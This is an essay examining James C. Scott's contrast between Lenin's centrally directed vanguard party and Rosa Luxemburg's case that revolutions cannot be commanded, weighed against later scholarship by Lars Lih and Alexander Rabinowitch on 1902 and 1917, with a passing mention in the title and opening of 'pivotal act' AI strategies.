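# James C. Scott on Lenin and Luxemburg, and the comparison with "pivotal act" strategies for AI

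## Lenin's plan for a revolution, as Scott reads it

James C. Scott was a political scientist at Yale University who wrote about peasants and the states that govern them. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he asks why so many well-meant schemes to improve human life have gone so badly, from Soviet collective farms to forced resettlement in Tanzania. Chapter 5, on revolutions (from p. 147 in the Yale University Press edition), contrasts Vladimir Lenin, who led the Bolsheviks to power in Russia in 1917, with Rosa Luxemburg, a Marxist active in Poland and Germany who held that no one can direct a revolution from above. Critics have since made similar arguments against some strategies for advanced artificial intelligence in which one small group acts for everybody.

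Scott began with the narrower question of why states always seem to be at odds with people who move around. His answer relied on an idea he calls legibility. Early states knew very little about their subjects, so officials introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers, which let them understand local life from the capital. Scott regards such simplification as ordinary and often useful, since citizenship and welfare depend on it. It is also the first of four conditions that he thinks must all hold before a planned scheme becomes a full disaster. The second is high modernism, his name for the belief that experts can redesign society from above on scientific principles. The others are an authoritarian state willing to force the design through, and a civil society too weak to resist, usually after war, revolution or economic collapse. But Scott thinks high modernism could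 even spur reform where planners had to bargain with organised citizens.

The four conditions explain how planners manage to impose their plans. Scott uses the work-to-rule strike, in which employees nearly halt production by following every regulation to the letter, to explain why the plans then fail. Any factory, farm or city depends on habits and improvisations that its rule book leaves out. Scott calls this practical knowledge by the Greek word metis. People gain it by experience in a particular place or trade and can hardly write it down as rules. A planner who ignores or suppresses metis destroys something the plan depended on. Scott adds that he is not arguing against all planning or against the state in general, and that local custom often involves domination.

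Chapters 4 and 5 each pair a high modernist with a critic. In chapter 4, the high modernist is the architect Le Corbusier, who wanted to replace the disorder of old cities with a single rational design. The critic is Jane Jacobs, an American writer who studied city neighbourhoods at street level and thought no planner could create one. In chapter 5, Scott compares Lenin to Le Corbusier and Luxemburg to Jacobs. He gives a smaller role to Aleksandra Kollontay, a Bolshevik who opposed many of Lenin's policies after 1917.

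### The argument of *What Is To Be Done?*

Scott takes his account of Lenin chiefly from one pamphlet, *What Is To Be Done?*, which he dates to 1903. The Stuttgart publisher Dietz actually issued it in early March 1902, and Lenin had written it over the preceding autumn and winter. The error does little damage to Scott's argument, which depends only on the pamphlet preceding the Russian revolution of 1905, but it obscures the setting. The Bolsheviks did not exist until the Russian Social Democrats (as Marxist socialists then called themselves) split in 1903, so Scott is reading a later party back into the text when he has Lenin contrasting his opponents with "the Bolsheviks". In 1902 Lenin was writing for an underground newspaper, *Iskra*, against rival socialists whom he called Economists. They held that politics should follow the workers' struggle over wages and conditions.

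Lenin starts from the strikes of the 1890s. He grants that they were a great advance on the machine-breaking of earlier decades, because the strikers made definite demands, chose their moment and discussed what had happened in other towns. Yet he still calls them spontaneous, the usual English word for action by workers that no party has ordered, though scholars dispute whether it translates his Russian term well. He says the strikers were fighting their employers but did not yet see their interests as irreconcilable with the whole political and social order, and could not have. According to Lenin, the history of all countries shows that workers on their own develop only trade-union consciousness, the conviction that they must combine, fight employers and press the government for labour laws.

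Socialist theory, by contrast, developed among intellectuals, independently of the strikes. This was true in Russia as it had been of Marx and Engels, who came from the educated bourgeoisie. Lenin supports the point with a long quotation from Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German Social Democracy, who had criticised a new draft programme for the Austrian party. According to the draft, the growth of capitalism would itself make workers conscious that socialism was possible and necessary. Kautsky thought this plainly false. He wrote that socialism and the class struggle arise side by side but under different conditions, because socialism requires deep scientific knowledge, which the bourgeois intelligentsia possess. In his account, intellectuals pass the theory to the more developed workers, who bring it into the struggle where they can. Lenin calls Kautsky's words "profoundly true and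 important".

Most of the rest of Lenin's argument depends on the premise that a society divided into classes has only two ideologies, bourgeois and socialist, and that any weakening of socialist ideology strengthens bourgeois ideology. This premise lets him treat a trade unionist's outlook as bourgeois rather than merely unfinished, and conclude that socialists have a duty to combat spontaneity. He argues that workers left alone drift towards bourgeois ideas because those ideas are older, better developed and have far more means of circulation. He cites Berlin, where Ferdinand Lassalle and his successors needed years of struggle to win the workers away from a liberal party.

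Lenin qualifies this view in two footnotes. In the first, he says that workers do help create socialist ideology, but as theorists, like the self-taught Proudhon and Weitling, and he wants many more workers to do the same. In the second, he agrees that the working class "spontaneously gravitates towards socialism", because socialist theory explains its misery better than any other, but he adds that bourgeois ideology influences it even more strongly. Scott reports the first footnote in an endnote and does not discuss the second.

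In the third chapter, Lenin also uses "from without" to mean that socialist consciousness must come from outside the conflict between workers and employers. To understand politics, he argues, workers have to know how every class relates to the state, and they cannot learn this in a factory. His model socialist is therefore a tribune of the people, who takes up the grievances of students, religious sects and schoolteachers as well as those of strikers. He considers the trade-union secretary an inadequate model.

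Lenin's design for the party rests partly on this theory and partly on the need to evade the police. In a typical study circle, as he describes it, some students make contact with workers, print leaflets, move on to a newspaper or a demonstration, and are in prison within months. The police have usually known the leaders since their student days. They let the circle develop before making arrests, and leave a few members at liberty "for breeding". The journal *Svoboda* had argued that a movement should therefore rest on the masses, since the police can catch a dozen wise men more easily than a hundred fools. Lenin replies that the dozen are much harder to catch if they are professionals. He wants two kinds of organisation kept strictly apart. Trade unions should be as broad and public as conditions allow, while the organisation of revolutionaries should be small, as secret as possible, and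 made up of people who do nothing else. All distinction between workers and intellectuals should disappear within it, and the party should support promising workers so that they need not spend eleven hours a day in a factory.

### From the metaphors to the machine

Scott summarises most of these steps, but his own contribution is his analysis of Lenin's figures of speech. He thinks they set the pamphlet's tone and limit what Lenin can say in it. He gives most weight to images of the classroom, in which the party teaches the workers, and of the army, in which the party is a general staff and the workers are raw recruits already under fire. Only the staff can see the whole battlefield, so only the staff can decide when to attack or hold back. Scott finds the same relation between party and workers in the word "masses", which suggests weight and number without history or ideas, and in Lenin's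 enthusiasm for a party newspaper, a medium better at sending messages than receiving them.

Lenin also compares revolution to construction, asking how bricklayers working on different parts of an enormous structure can find the right place for each brick unless someone stretches a line for them. In Scott's reading, the party holds the blueprint, and the workers carry out their allotted part of it, trusting that the architects know what they are doing. The next comparison is with a factory, where managers and engineers understand the purpose of the whole and the workers do not. Scott argues that Lenin has turned a subject full of popular anger and disputed ends into a discussion of specialisation and efficient means. "The vanguard party is a machine to produce a revolution," Scott writes. A vanguard party is a small, disciplined party of full-time revolutionaries that claims to lead the working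 class because it understands history better. If the party's judgments are scientific, there is no place for politics inside it, just as engineers would not put the layout of a factory floor to a vote of the workforce. Scott thinks the party's relation to the workers then comes close to that of a capitalist entrepreneur, who has different ends but the same problem of deploying labour.

Scott reads a lot into a polemic, and some of the passages support his reading less than he suggests. The line that guides the bricklayers is the newspaper *Iskra*, as Scott notes, and the bricklayers seem to be the party's scattered local groups, not workers at large. Lenin anticipates the charge that whoever stretches the line wants to command, and he denies it. He says he wanted the line "respected because it was correct", not because an official organ had laid it. This only half answers Scott, who objects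 precisely to the party claiming authority on the ground that it is correct. Still, local committees were free to reject Lenin's proposal, which makes it quite different from a blueprint handed to a workforce.

Scott's image of the party as a schoolroom has weaker support in Lenin's text. To show the party instructing the workers, Scott quotes Lenin's phrase about dictating "a positive programme of action" and his demand that the other units of the army admit who is in the vanguard. In both passages Lenin is speaking of other opposition groups: students, discontented members of the provincial councils, radicals and liberals. He took the phrase about dictating from an opponent and is using it in reply. A few pages earlier he imagines a worker telling the intellectuals "we are not children" and asking them for political knowledge instead of lectures on factory conditions. Scott also rightly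 finds a cultural judgment in a passage where Lenin wants to raise workers to the level of revolutionaries without sinking to the level of the average worker. But in the same paragraph Lenin accuses his opponents of insulting workers by talking down to them, and tells these opponents to "leave pedagogics to the pedagogues".

Scott's reading conflicts most sharply with Lenin's text where he says of the masses that the party "must literally do their thinking for them". Lenin had written that concentrating secret work in the hands of a few professionals does not mean that they will "do the thinking for all". He had also predicted that more people would write for and distribute the illegal press once professionals ran its hidden side. Scott does not mention this prediction, which is open to doubt but is the passage in the pamphlet that most directly counters his reading. The historian Lars Lih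 offers a rival interpretation of the whole work, in which Lenin is optimistic about workers.

### Secrecy and the police

Lenin himself argued that Russia left him no choice about how to organise his party. A democratic party, he says, needs full publicity and elections to every office. The German Social Democrats had both, because the whole country could watch a politician's career and judge it. Under the tsar, a revolutionary had to hide his identity from nine out of ten of the people voting for him, so Lenin called party democracy a "useless and harmful toy" that would mainly help the police plan raids.

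Scott accepts that this was a real reason for the secrecy, and says that if it had been the only one, he would treat the secrecy as a concession to local conditions. He thinks the secrecy was also meant to protect the party from "contamination from below". If workers left to themselves always fall back into trade unionism, then their actual views are a constant danger to the party, and it needs protection from workers as well as from the police. As evidence, Scott quotes Lenin's claim that a secret organisation with a firm theory need not fear that "outside" elements will divert the movement from its path. He writes that there is "no other way to interpret" such passages.

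The surrounding page favours another reading of the sentence. Lenin has just been discussing helpers from "the most varied classes" who could do small jobs for the movement without joining it: a factory inspector with information to pass on, clerks in the post office and the customs, even people in the police and at Court. These are probably the outsiders he means. If so, the sentence shows that Lenin worried about dilution by sympathisers, but it is little evidence of his view of workers in particular. Scott's larger claim does not depend on this sentence, though. Elsewhere in the chapter Lenin says that the more people are drawn spontaneously into the struggle, the more solid the organisation must be, because demagogues find it easy to sidetrack "the more backward sections of the masses". There he fears workers' opinions, or at least what others might do with them, rather than the police.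 That fear justifies having a firm core of leaders but not, by itself, hiding them.

Scott also mentions that Lenin and his colleagues spoke of infection and "petit-bourgeois bacilli", but the example in his endnote comes from a party congress in 1921, when the Bolsheviks held power and were putting down a revolt. In the 1902 pamphlet, Lenin applies the metaphor to socialists, using the phrase "revolutionary bacilli" for the intelligentsia.

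### The state and the farm

Because a single polemic from 1902 would be thin evidence that Lenin was a high modernist, Scott looks for the same outlook in two other works. *State and Revolution*, written in August and September 1917, is harder to read this way because its tone is egalitarian and at times close to anarchism. Scott attributes some of this to tactics, since the Bolsheviks needed popular unrest to bring down the provisional government, whether or not they controlled it. But he finds that Lenin still calls the Marxist vanguard the teacher and guide of working people, and still expects it to use state force to lead the peasants and other non-proletarians into a socialist economy. Lenin also believes that capitalism has reduced administration to registering, filing and checking, which any literate person could do for a workman's wage. Scott argues that this apparently democratic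 idea leaves people with nothing to decide, because the revolution puts a new party in command while everyone else goes on with the same jobs. In the spring of 1918, shortly after taking power, Lenin wrote that large-scale industry requires thousands to subordinate their will to the will of one person while they are at work.

In *The Agrarian Question*, written between 1901 and 1907, Lenin treats the family farm as a relic that machinery will eliminate, as power looms had eliminated hand-weaving. Economists at the time had considerable evidence against him, much of it from Germany and Austria, where small farmers sold to the market and remained competitive. They argued that careful breeding and manuring paid better than machines, and that farms gained little or nothing by growing beyond the size of an average family farm. Lenin answered that such farms survived only by overworking and underfeeding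 the family and its animals. Scott concedes that this happened but finds the proof incomplete. He is more interested in Lenin's certainty that farming must follow the path of manufacturing, which left little room for what peasants knew about their own land. He sees the same certainty in Lenin's later passion for electricity, which flows outward from a central station along planned lines.

Scott warns that this portrait simplifies "an exceptionally complex thinker". In practice, Lenin could read the popular mood and retreat when he had to, and Scott thinks these skills contributed more to his success than his high modernism did. During the revolution he encouraged peasants to seize land and rural councils to learn from their own mistakes. After the civil war he shelved collective farming and allowed small trade, and some historians doubt that he would ever have forced collectivisation through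 as Stalin did. Scott accepts these points but still believes the core of Lenin's outlook survived, because of how Lenin explained the retreat of 1921. Lenin said that small farmers would have their freedom until large-scale machinery had transformed them, and that reshaping their psychology and habits was "a task requiring generations".

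## Luxemburg's case that a revolution cannot be commanded

Luxemburg agreed with Lenin about much. Scott points out that both thought the contradictions of capitalism made revolution inevitable, and both rejected gradual reform as a route to socialism. Luxemburg also wanted a vanguard party, since most workers know their own factory or town and a party can see more of the whole. Like Lenin, she compared the party to a factory manager to explain why a worker might do well to follow instructions whose purpose he could not see. But she expected the workers to keep surprising the party and teaching it things, whereas Lenin, as Scott reads him, gave the party a near monopoly on knowledge.

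Scott adds that neither Lenin nor Luxemburg had a "sociology of the party". They readily explained how trade-union officials came to have interests of their own, but it did not occur to them that the party's intellectuals might too. He is wrong about Luxemburg. In the second half of her 1904 essay on the Russian party, which a later publisher reprinted as *Leninism or Marxism*, she says that parliamentary politics attracts careerists and lifts intellectuals above the workers. In a young movement, she thinks, such people will prefer strict centralism because it puts everything in their hands. She warns that nothing would more surely enslave the Russian workers to "an intellectual elite hungry for power" than Lenin's plan. She also mocks the Russian revolutionary whose ego, crushed by the tsar, recovers by proclaiming a committee the all-powerful director of history. Scott's remark fits Lenin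 better. By her account, Lenin blamed intellectuals for indiscipline but wanted to correct it with a stronger Central Committee, which intellectuals would staff.

### The quarrel of 1904

In her 1904 essay *Organizational Questions of the Russian Social Democracy*, Luxemburg names Lenin's book *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* as her target. Scott, however, describes the essay as a direct reply to *What Is To Be Done?*, the earlier pamphlet from which he draws his portrait of Lenin. Lenin wrote the later book after the 1903 congress, where the Russian party had split over who counted as a member and who should edit *Iskra*. Much of the essay concerns a Central Committee's powers to appoint and dissolve local committees, which was the issue after the congress. Even the passage on factory discipline that Scott quotes as a refutation of *What Is To Be Done?* answers a page of the later book.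 Lenin wanted a separate corps of active revolutionaries in both works, so a good part of Luxemburg's criticism applies to both, though she does not answer the pamphlet point by point.

Lenin thought she had misread the later book too. In a reply also called *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, written in September 1904 and first published in 1930, he says that his draft rules gave the Central Committee no right to organise local committees. That right was added by a commission on which his opponents held three of the five seats. He claims to have defended only the principle that the decisions of one congress bind the party until the next. These are fair criticisms of Luxemburg's account of Russian party affairs. He is less convincing about the sentence she relies on most, which defines a revolutionary Social Democrat as a Jacobin joined to the organised workers. (The Jacobins were the radicals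 who ruled France by terror in 1793 and 1794.) Lenin answers that an opponent brought up the Jacobins first, but he does not disown the sentence.

Luxemburg supported centralism in principle, and wanted a single party for the whole empire rather than a federation of national groups. But she objected that Lenin had copied the centralism of Louis-Auguste Blanqui, a French revolutionary who hoped to seize power with a small band of conspirators. Blanqui's followers needed the people only on the day of the uprising, so they could settle the plan beforehand and expect members to carry it out. She argued that a Social Democratic party recruits workers during the struggle, and that they learn its aims by taking part, so a committee has no finished plan to hand down.

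As evidence, she lists the main turns in Russian tactics over the previous decade, among them the St Petersburg textile strike of 1896, the student demonstrations of 1901 and a general strike at Rostov-on-Don. Party leaders had invented none of them. She thinks a powerful centre would probably have made matters worse, because leading committees tend to be more cautious than the crowd. Her later account of Rostov, in *The Mass Strike* (1906), complicates that example. She reports that a local Social Democratic committee had called out the railway workshops over a wage cut, but that nobody had planned for the strike to spread to every industry in the town, with daily open-air meetings of fifteen to twenty thousand people. Luxemburg can call a strike "spontaneous" even when many people helped to organise it, as long as no central body designed the result.

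### The strikes of 1905

Luxemburg wrote *The Mass Strike* for German socialists, who were arguing over whether to adopt the tactic. Some, including the reformist Eduard Bernstein, wanted to try it, while trade-union leaders meeting in Cologne wanted to stop people even advocating it. Luxemburg accuses both sides of treating a mass strike like a pocket-knife that its owner can keep folded or open as he pleases. When she attacks a hollow scheme drawn up by "the highest committees", she is describing the picture that emerged from discussions in Germany. Scott misses this context and says that she is clearly referring to Lenin.

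Luxemburg contrasts that picture with the events in Russia. In January 1905 the Putilov works in St Petersburg dismissed two men for belonging to a legal trade union, of a type that government agents had founded to keep workers out of politics. All 12,000 employees struck on 16 January. Social Democrats urged them to add an eight-hour day and freedom of speech to their demands, and within days 140,000 people had stopped work. On 22 January a priest, Father Gapon, led 200,000 workers to the tsar's palace, where soldiers fired on them. Strikes followed in every industrial centre of the empire, so quickly that the parties could barely write appeals fast enough to keep up.

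By the spring the general strike had broken up into countless local disputes over pay and hours. Luxemburg thinks this kept the revolution alive, because each strike altered the conditions for the next, though she imagines a believer in orderly, disciplined campaigns calling it a great mistake. Twenty-two large metal factories in Warsaw conceded a nine-hour day and a 25 per cent pay rise after four to five weeks. Some employers later withdrew their concessions, which set off new strikes. In the larger factories, employers now had to negotiate with workers' committees. Scott adds that higher wages might lead firms to merge, bring in machines and supervise people differently, so that the next dispute would begin in a changed industry. He traces this way of thinking to Luxemburg's doctoral thesis on the industrial development of Poland.

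The workers changed as well. In Russia unions grew out of the strikes. Seventy tailors founded one at a meeting in a wood, and forty new unions appeared in St Petersburg in October and November. German union leaders, by contrast, believed that they needed strong organisations before they could risk a mass strike, and feared that a revolution would smash the ones they had. When a quarrel over the Russian railwaymen's pension fund set off another general strike in October, the strikers had much clearer political aims than in January, and the tsar promised a constitution.

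Gains could also provoke a damaging response. That autumn the workers of St Petersburg decided to walk out each day after eight hours, and within a week had imposed the eight-hour day throughout the city. Employers threatened to close their factories, and a lockout put 45,000 to 50,000 people out of work for a month. The lockout greatly weakened the next general strike, in December, which turned into barricade fighting in Moscow and ended in defeat.

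Luxemburg gives two examples of committees that tried to control such strikes and failed. In 1903 the Social Democrats of Nikolaev, a port on the Black Sea, wanted to put off a general strike until the troops had left for manoeuvres, but the workers struck anyway. In August 1906 the Central Committee called a strike over the tsar's dissolution of the Duma, the new parliament, but few workers responded.

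Luxemburg acknowledges that Social Democrats had also called effective strikes in Baku, Warsaw, Lodz and St Petersburg, and that they stopped all work in Warsaw on May Day 1905. She argues that a disciplined party can order a short demonstration or a strike in one town, but not the months or years of strikes that make up a revolution. She compares the first to a display of warships off a foreign port and the second to a naval war. Disputes like the one at the Putilov works happened in Germany every day and went no further, because German society was not already breaking down. Russian society was, and so many local and general causes acted on one another there that no committee could tell which dispute would spread. She says this was not because the workers were backward, but because "revolutions do not allow anyone to play the schoolmaster with them".

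Luxemburg still gives the party more to do than Scott suggests when he says that professional revolutionaries could not much affect the flood. In her view, Social Democrats must take political leadership, give the signal for the fight and keep their tactics at least as bold as their strength allows. According to Workers' Liberty's *Rosa Luxemburg on 1905* (2019), she also insists in her 1905 articles that the mass strike must at some point move on to an armed uprising. She says that resolute tactics make strikes break out "of themselves", while workers ignore the calls of a party whose tactics are timid. This weakens her example from 1906, because the Central Committee may have failed by misjudging the workers, who by her account had no appetite for mere demonstrations, and a better committee might have done better.

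### Why command would do harm even if it worked

The argument so far concerns whether central command can work. Luxemburg also thought it would do harm even if it worked. Scott combines the two claims when he says she found Lenin's general staff "both utterly unrealistic and morally distasteful", but they need different evidence. If a committee planned a revolution and carried it out as planned, that would count against the claim that command fails, but not against the claim that it does harm. Luxemburg's concern was that the victorious party would be left with a working class that knew only how to obey, when socialism, as she understood it, requires workers who can govern themselves.

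Luxemburg makes this argument in 1904 in reply to Lenin, who, in her reading, had praised the factory for teaching discipline. She says the word can mean either the obedience of a body with a thousand limbs and no will or its opposite, the voluntary cooperation of people who know what they want. Factories, barracks and government offices had taught workers obedience, which they would have to unlearn. A central committee that gave orders in the employer's place would preserve that habit. For the same reason, she rejects the idea that a committee might hold absolute power "provisionally", until there were enough politically experienced workers to control the party.

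Her evidence here is thinner than her evidence about strikes. It comes mostly from the early years of German socialism, when two parties competed. Lassalle had founded the General Association of German Workers in 1863 and it was strictly centralised, while a later party, founded at Eisenach, left its local groups more freedom. Luxemburg says the Eisenachers did far more to awaken German workers despite their confused tactics, and she points to the number of workers' publications in the provinces. The two parties surely differed in other ways too. Her conclusion also depends on what one wants from socialism. Someone who cared only about ending private ownership, whoever ended it, could accept all her history and still prefer command.

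If the aim is a working class able to rule, its mistakes are useful. Luxemburg thought that workers in a real revolutionary movement gained far more from their own mistakes than from "the infallibility of the cleverest Central Committee". A committee that was always right would leave everyone else with no practice in judging. She also did not believe that any committee could always be right, because the movement had to avoid both shrinking into a sect and settling for mere reform, and it could deal with such dangers only after they had taken a practical form. She thought Lenin was naive to hope that a clause in the party rules could keep out opportunism.

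This defence of error assumes that the movement survives its errors. Luxemburg knew that defeats could be deadly. She describes how soldiers in Kiev in 1903 fired on strikers who were sitting on a railway line with their families, killing thirty to forty people. But she believed that the workers' intellectual growth guaranteed their "further irresistible progress", so a defeat could only be a lesson. Without that Marxist confidence, her argument applies only to mistakes from which a movement can recover.

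### The warning of 1918

Luxemburg returned to the subject in an essay she wrote in a German prison in the autumn of 1918, when the Bolsheviks had been in power for about a year. She had not finished it when right-wing paramilitaries killed her in January 1919. Paul Levi published it in 1922 (Scott says 1921) as *The Russian Revolution*.

Lenin had described the socialist state as, in effect, the capitalist state turned upside down, now used to oppress the bourgeoisie. Luxemburg thought this missed the most important difference, which is that a bourgeois government can manage without much political education among the mass of the people, while a working-class government cannot exist without it. She wanted a dictatorship of the whole working class, exercised in public, rather than liberal democracy. She criticised Kautsky for choosing bourgeois democracy, and she criticised Lenin and his closest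 colleague, Leon Trotsky, for choosing the dictatorship of "a handful of persons". Scott says that she meant political freedom for workers and not for enemy classes, though this is hard to reconcile with her demand for general elections and an unrestricted press.

Trotsky had argued that the Constituent Assembly should not meet because circumstances had changed since its election. In Scott's summary, Luxemburg replied that only an active public life could make up for the faults of elected bodies, and that the Bolsheviks had suppressed it. She argued that no party programme contained instructions for building socialism. It was "new territory", where only experience could correct mistakes, so a government that silenced people would lose their corrections and deprive them of a political education. Without elections, a free press and free assembly, she expected the soviets (the workers' councils)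 to become lifeless too. A dozen leaders would then decide everything, and Luxemburg (1918), in *The Problem of Dictatorship*, describes an elite of workers summoned now and then to applaud their speeches and pass their resolutions unanimously. She calls this "a clique affair" and predicts that it will brutalise public life, with assassination attempts and the shooting of hostages. A teaching edition of *The Russian Revolution* records that seventy years later, dissidents in East Germany took a sentence from the essay, "Freedom is always and exclusively freedom for the one who thinks differently", to the state's annual parade in her honour.

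### The physician and the patient

Scott compares Lenin to an engineer who means to shape the working class, his raw material, to his design. He compares Luxemburg to a physician, whose patient's constitution limits what any treatment can do and whose patient's history affects the result. The medical comparison fits her view that a revolution has a life of its own, but it fits her second objection less well, since a patient can recover without learning any medicine and Luxemburg wanted the workers to take charge themselves. Scott's other image, of a teacher who may learn from unruly pupils, comes closer. He also overstates the contrast in language when he says that she avoided military and engineering metaphors. She calls the mass strike the revolution's "most powerful driving wheel", and writes of the party's troops and its battle array.

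Aleksandra Kollontay made similar criticisms from within the Bolshevik party. She had read Luxemburg early in the century and met her in Germany. After the revolution she headed the party's women's section, where she had to bargain with state offices on behalf of women who had organised crèches and canteens. By early 1921 she was close to the Workers' Opposition, a group of Bolshevik trade unionists who wanted a congress of producers, freely elected from the unions, to direct industry. In a pamphlet written just before the party's Tenth Congress in 1921, she described how officials obstructed workers who tried to get firewood or open a dining hall or a nursery, until the workers gave up and said that the officials could look after them. She still wanted experts, working in technical centres that would serve the factories at the producers' request, much as an agricultural advice service works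 for farmers. But she argued that experts trained under capitalism could not invent its successor by themselves, any more than the cleverest managers of feudal estates could have invented capitalism. Her proposal that the unions run production gave Luxemburg's general argument a concrete form. Lenin regarded the pamphlet as close to treason, and the party banned the Workers' Opposition. Kollontay survived in ceremonial and ambassadorial posts, on the understanding that she would keep her criticism to herself.

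## Whether the texts and events bear Scott out

Scott's case against Lenin depends on his reading of *What Is To Be Done?* and on a claim about what happened in Russia after the tsar fell. Lars Lih, a historian of Bolshevism, disputes that reading at length in *Lenin Rediscovered* (2006), published eight years after Scott's book. It contains a new translation of the pamphlet and a commentary about four times as long.

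### Lih's Lenin

Lih (2010), in *Scotching the myths about Lenin's "What is to be done"*, says that Lenin wanted a party as much like the German Social Democrats as possible, which would help to overthrow the tsar and could then become something better. The German party ran hundreds of publications as well as choirs and cycling clubs, and it campaigned all year round. It could do this because German law, unlike Russian law, allowed it.

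Lenin took his theory from Germany too. Kautsky defined Social Democracy as the merger of socialism and the workers' movement, which had begun separately and were weak until they joined. Lenin had repeated this formula since 1894. According to Lih, Kautsky's passage about consciousness coming "from without" describes where socialist theory started and implies nothing about whether workers can grasp it. Hal Draper, an American Marxist who made a similar case before Lih, points out that Lenin more than once accused opponents of distorting these formulations.

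The word "spontaneity" is also a problem. According to Green Left's *Leninism for the 21st century*, Lih traces it to a 1929 translation. The Russian word, *stikhiinost*, also suggests an elemental force, like a flood. In an essay for Budgen, Kouvelakis and Žižek's *Lenin Reloaded* (2007), Lih explains that when Lenin made his notorious demand that socialists "divert" the movement from spontaneity, he was reusing a verb from critics of *Iskra*. In the autumn of 1901, they had written that ideologues, however inspired, could not divert the movement from the path set by material conditions. Lenin replied that Lassalle had done exactly this in Berlin. Lih adds that Lassalle used only persuasion, on workers who were already stirring.

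Lih compares Lenin to a revivalist preacher, sure that crowds will convert once they hear the word. Most readers have thought instead that Lenin expected his followers to lapse and so kept them under tight control. Lih has good passages to cite. Lenin asks why Russian workers protest so little against police brutality or the persecution of religious sects, and he blames socialists for failing to tell them about these abuses. Lih also distinguishes conspiracy from *konspiratsiia*, the underground's term for the working rules that kept people out of prison. Russian socialists needed these rules to spread leaflets and news as widely as they could, whereas conspirators keep their knowledge within a small group.

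If Lih is right, Scott has to give up his claim that Lenin wanted secrecy partly to protect the party from workers' opinions. He also has to soften his claims about the newspaper, because *Iskra* depended on local committees to send in reports as well as to distribute copies. But the reports were mostly about grievances and events. Lenin did not expect them to change the party's theory, just as a revivalist does not expect the crowd to change his theology. Both of Lih's missionaries believe there is no salvation outside the word and denounce heretics. So Scott can keep his main complaint, that the party believes it already has the correct doctrine before it meets the people it means to lead.

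If Lenin was repeating German orthodoxy, then Scott's complaint about high modernism applies to the whole tradition of Kautsky's party. Luxemburg belonged to that party too, so the contrast between her and Lenin would be weaker. Lih thinks that her 1904 essay caricatured Lenin.

Even some of Lih's critics accept much of his account of 1902. In *Lenin, Bolshevism and Social Democratic Political Theory*, Marot (2015) says that Lih destroyed the textbook interpretation, and disagrees with him about 1917 instead. A more critical article, *Hegemony and Intervention*, objects that Lih has replaced one myth with another, in which Lenin never had an original idea. Lih is probably more reliable on Lenin's mood than on Lenin's theory. Lenin did write that workers left to themselves would end up under bourgeois influence, but he could have believed that and still been very confident that they would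 not be left to themselves.

Lih considers the pamphlet a poor guide to Lenin's general outlook because Lenin wrote it in a great hurry against one set of opponents. He recommends *To the Rural Poor* (1903) instead. In *Lenin's "Second Face"*, Zhou (2023) finds a more egalitarian Lenin in that work, one who wanted peasants to form free committees, work out their own needs and ally themselves directly with workers. Zhou still regards Lenin as strongly elitist elsewhere.

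### The two revolutions of 1917

Who took power, who kept it, and whether they achieved their stated aim are separate questions. On the first, Scott argues that the Bolsheviks contributed almost nothing to the revolution and then captured it. He quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that they found power lying in the street and picked it up. Workers occupied factories and peasants seized land without waiting for orders, and most peasants had never heard of the Bolsheviks. In January 1917 Lenin doubted that his generation would see the decisive battles.

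Scott is right about the fall of the tsar in February. New Politics, an American socialist journal, describes how the socialist groups in Petrograd (the wartime name of St Petersburg) planned leaflets, speeches and a demonstration or two for International Women's Day. Women textile workers went on strike instead, and threw snowballs at the larger factories to get the men to join them. The Provisional Government that replaced the tsar then had to share authority with the soviets.

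October is a harder case for Scott. Alexander Rabinowitch, the leading American historian of the revolution in Petrograd, grew up among Russian émigrés who agreed that a tightly knit band of fanatics had carried out a coup. In a Berlin lecture, Rabinowitch (2010) says the party's own minutes changed his mind. They showed local leaders arguing freely over strategy in an organisation that had grown from a small underground group into a mass party. Estimates of its membership when it emerged after February run from about 15,000 to 24,000. By the end of October it had some 350,000 members, so the great majority had joined in the previous eight months and could hardly have been the trained professionals Lenin called for in 1902.

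In July, soldiers and workers in Petrograd rose against the government. Radicals in the Bolsheviks' Military Organisation and city committee encouraged them, against the wishes of the Central Committee, and the rising failed. Rabinowitch found that the party stayed as loosely disciplined afterwards as before, though he had expected to find that it recovered by tightening its discipline. In mid-September (by the old Russian calendar, thirteen days behind the Western one), Lenin wrote from hiding to demand an immediate seizure of power, and the Central Committee ignored him. Rabinowitch thinks that an attempt then would have led to a worse defeat than July's, and that the party avoided it because it did not obey Lenin.

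On 10 October, ten of the twelve Central Committee members present voted for an armed uprising. But when local leaders asked around in the factories and barracks, they learned that few people would fight before the national Congress of Soviets met later that month. They therefore worked through a committee of the Petrograd soviet, which took control of most of the garrison and justified each step as a defence of the revolution. Alexander Kerensky, the prime minister, tried to stop them on 24 October and found he had almost no troops. Lenin got the direct attack he had wanted for over a month only after this, before dawn on the 25th.

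This history partly supports Scott and Luxemburg, since the party succeeded by following opinion in the factories and barracks and disregarding orders from the top. But Scott understates what the party did. Taking a garrison away from a government requires organisers whom soldiers trust, and the Bolsheviks had spent months earning that trust. Scott calls the October uprising "a crucial stroke" but says little about why it was crucial. In Rabinowitch's view, most delegates were arriving at the congress ready to form a coalition of all the socialist parties, and Lenin insisted on acting first to prevent one. The moderate socialists walked out in protest, which left the Bolsheviks to govern alone. If Rabinowitch is right, the timing of a small group's action decided who ruled afterwards, even though nobody had planned the wider revolution.

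Lih disputes this last point. In *Interview with Lars T. Lih* (2025), he says that soviet voters had elected the congress properly, that its majority was hostile to the moderates, and that talk of a popular wish for a broad coalition "has no factual basis". He adds that he is not trying to prove his version in the interview, and there is some evidence against it. During coalition talks after October, a worker from the Obukhov factory threatened to hang Lenin, Kerensky and Trotsky unless the parties reached an agreement.

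A reviewer of Rabinowitch's book on the October Revolution, in *Pursuing an Elusive Freedom*, objects on different grounds. The reviewer argues that disagreement is not the same as democracy, and that whatever democracy the party had may not explain its success. Rabinowitch's own claim is fairly modest. In a passage that Counterfire quotes, he says that flexibility had "at least as much" to do with the victory as discipline did.

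### The official story

Scott also argues that the victors rewrote the revolution to fit the plan. A tidy story of far-sighted leaders made their rule look inevitable and implied that workers could do nothing without them. For more than sixty years, he says, official history closely followed *What Is To Be Done?* Soviet historians called Rabinowitch a "bourgeois falsifier" when his first book, in 1968, described a divided party, which suggests how much the official version mattered.

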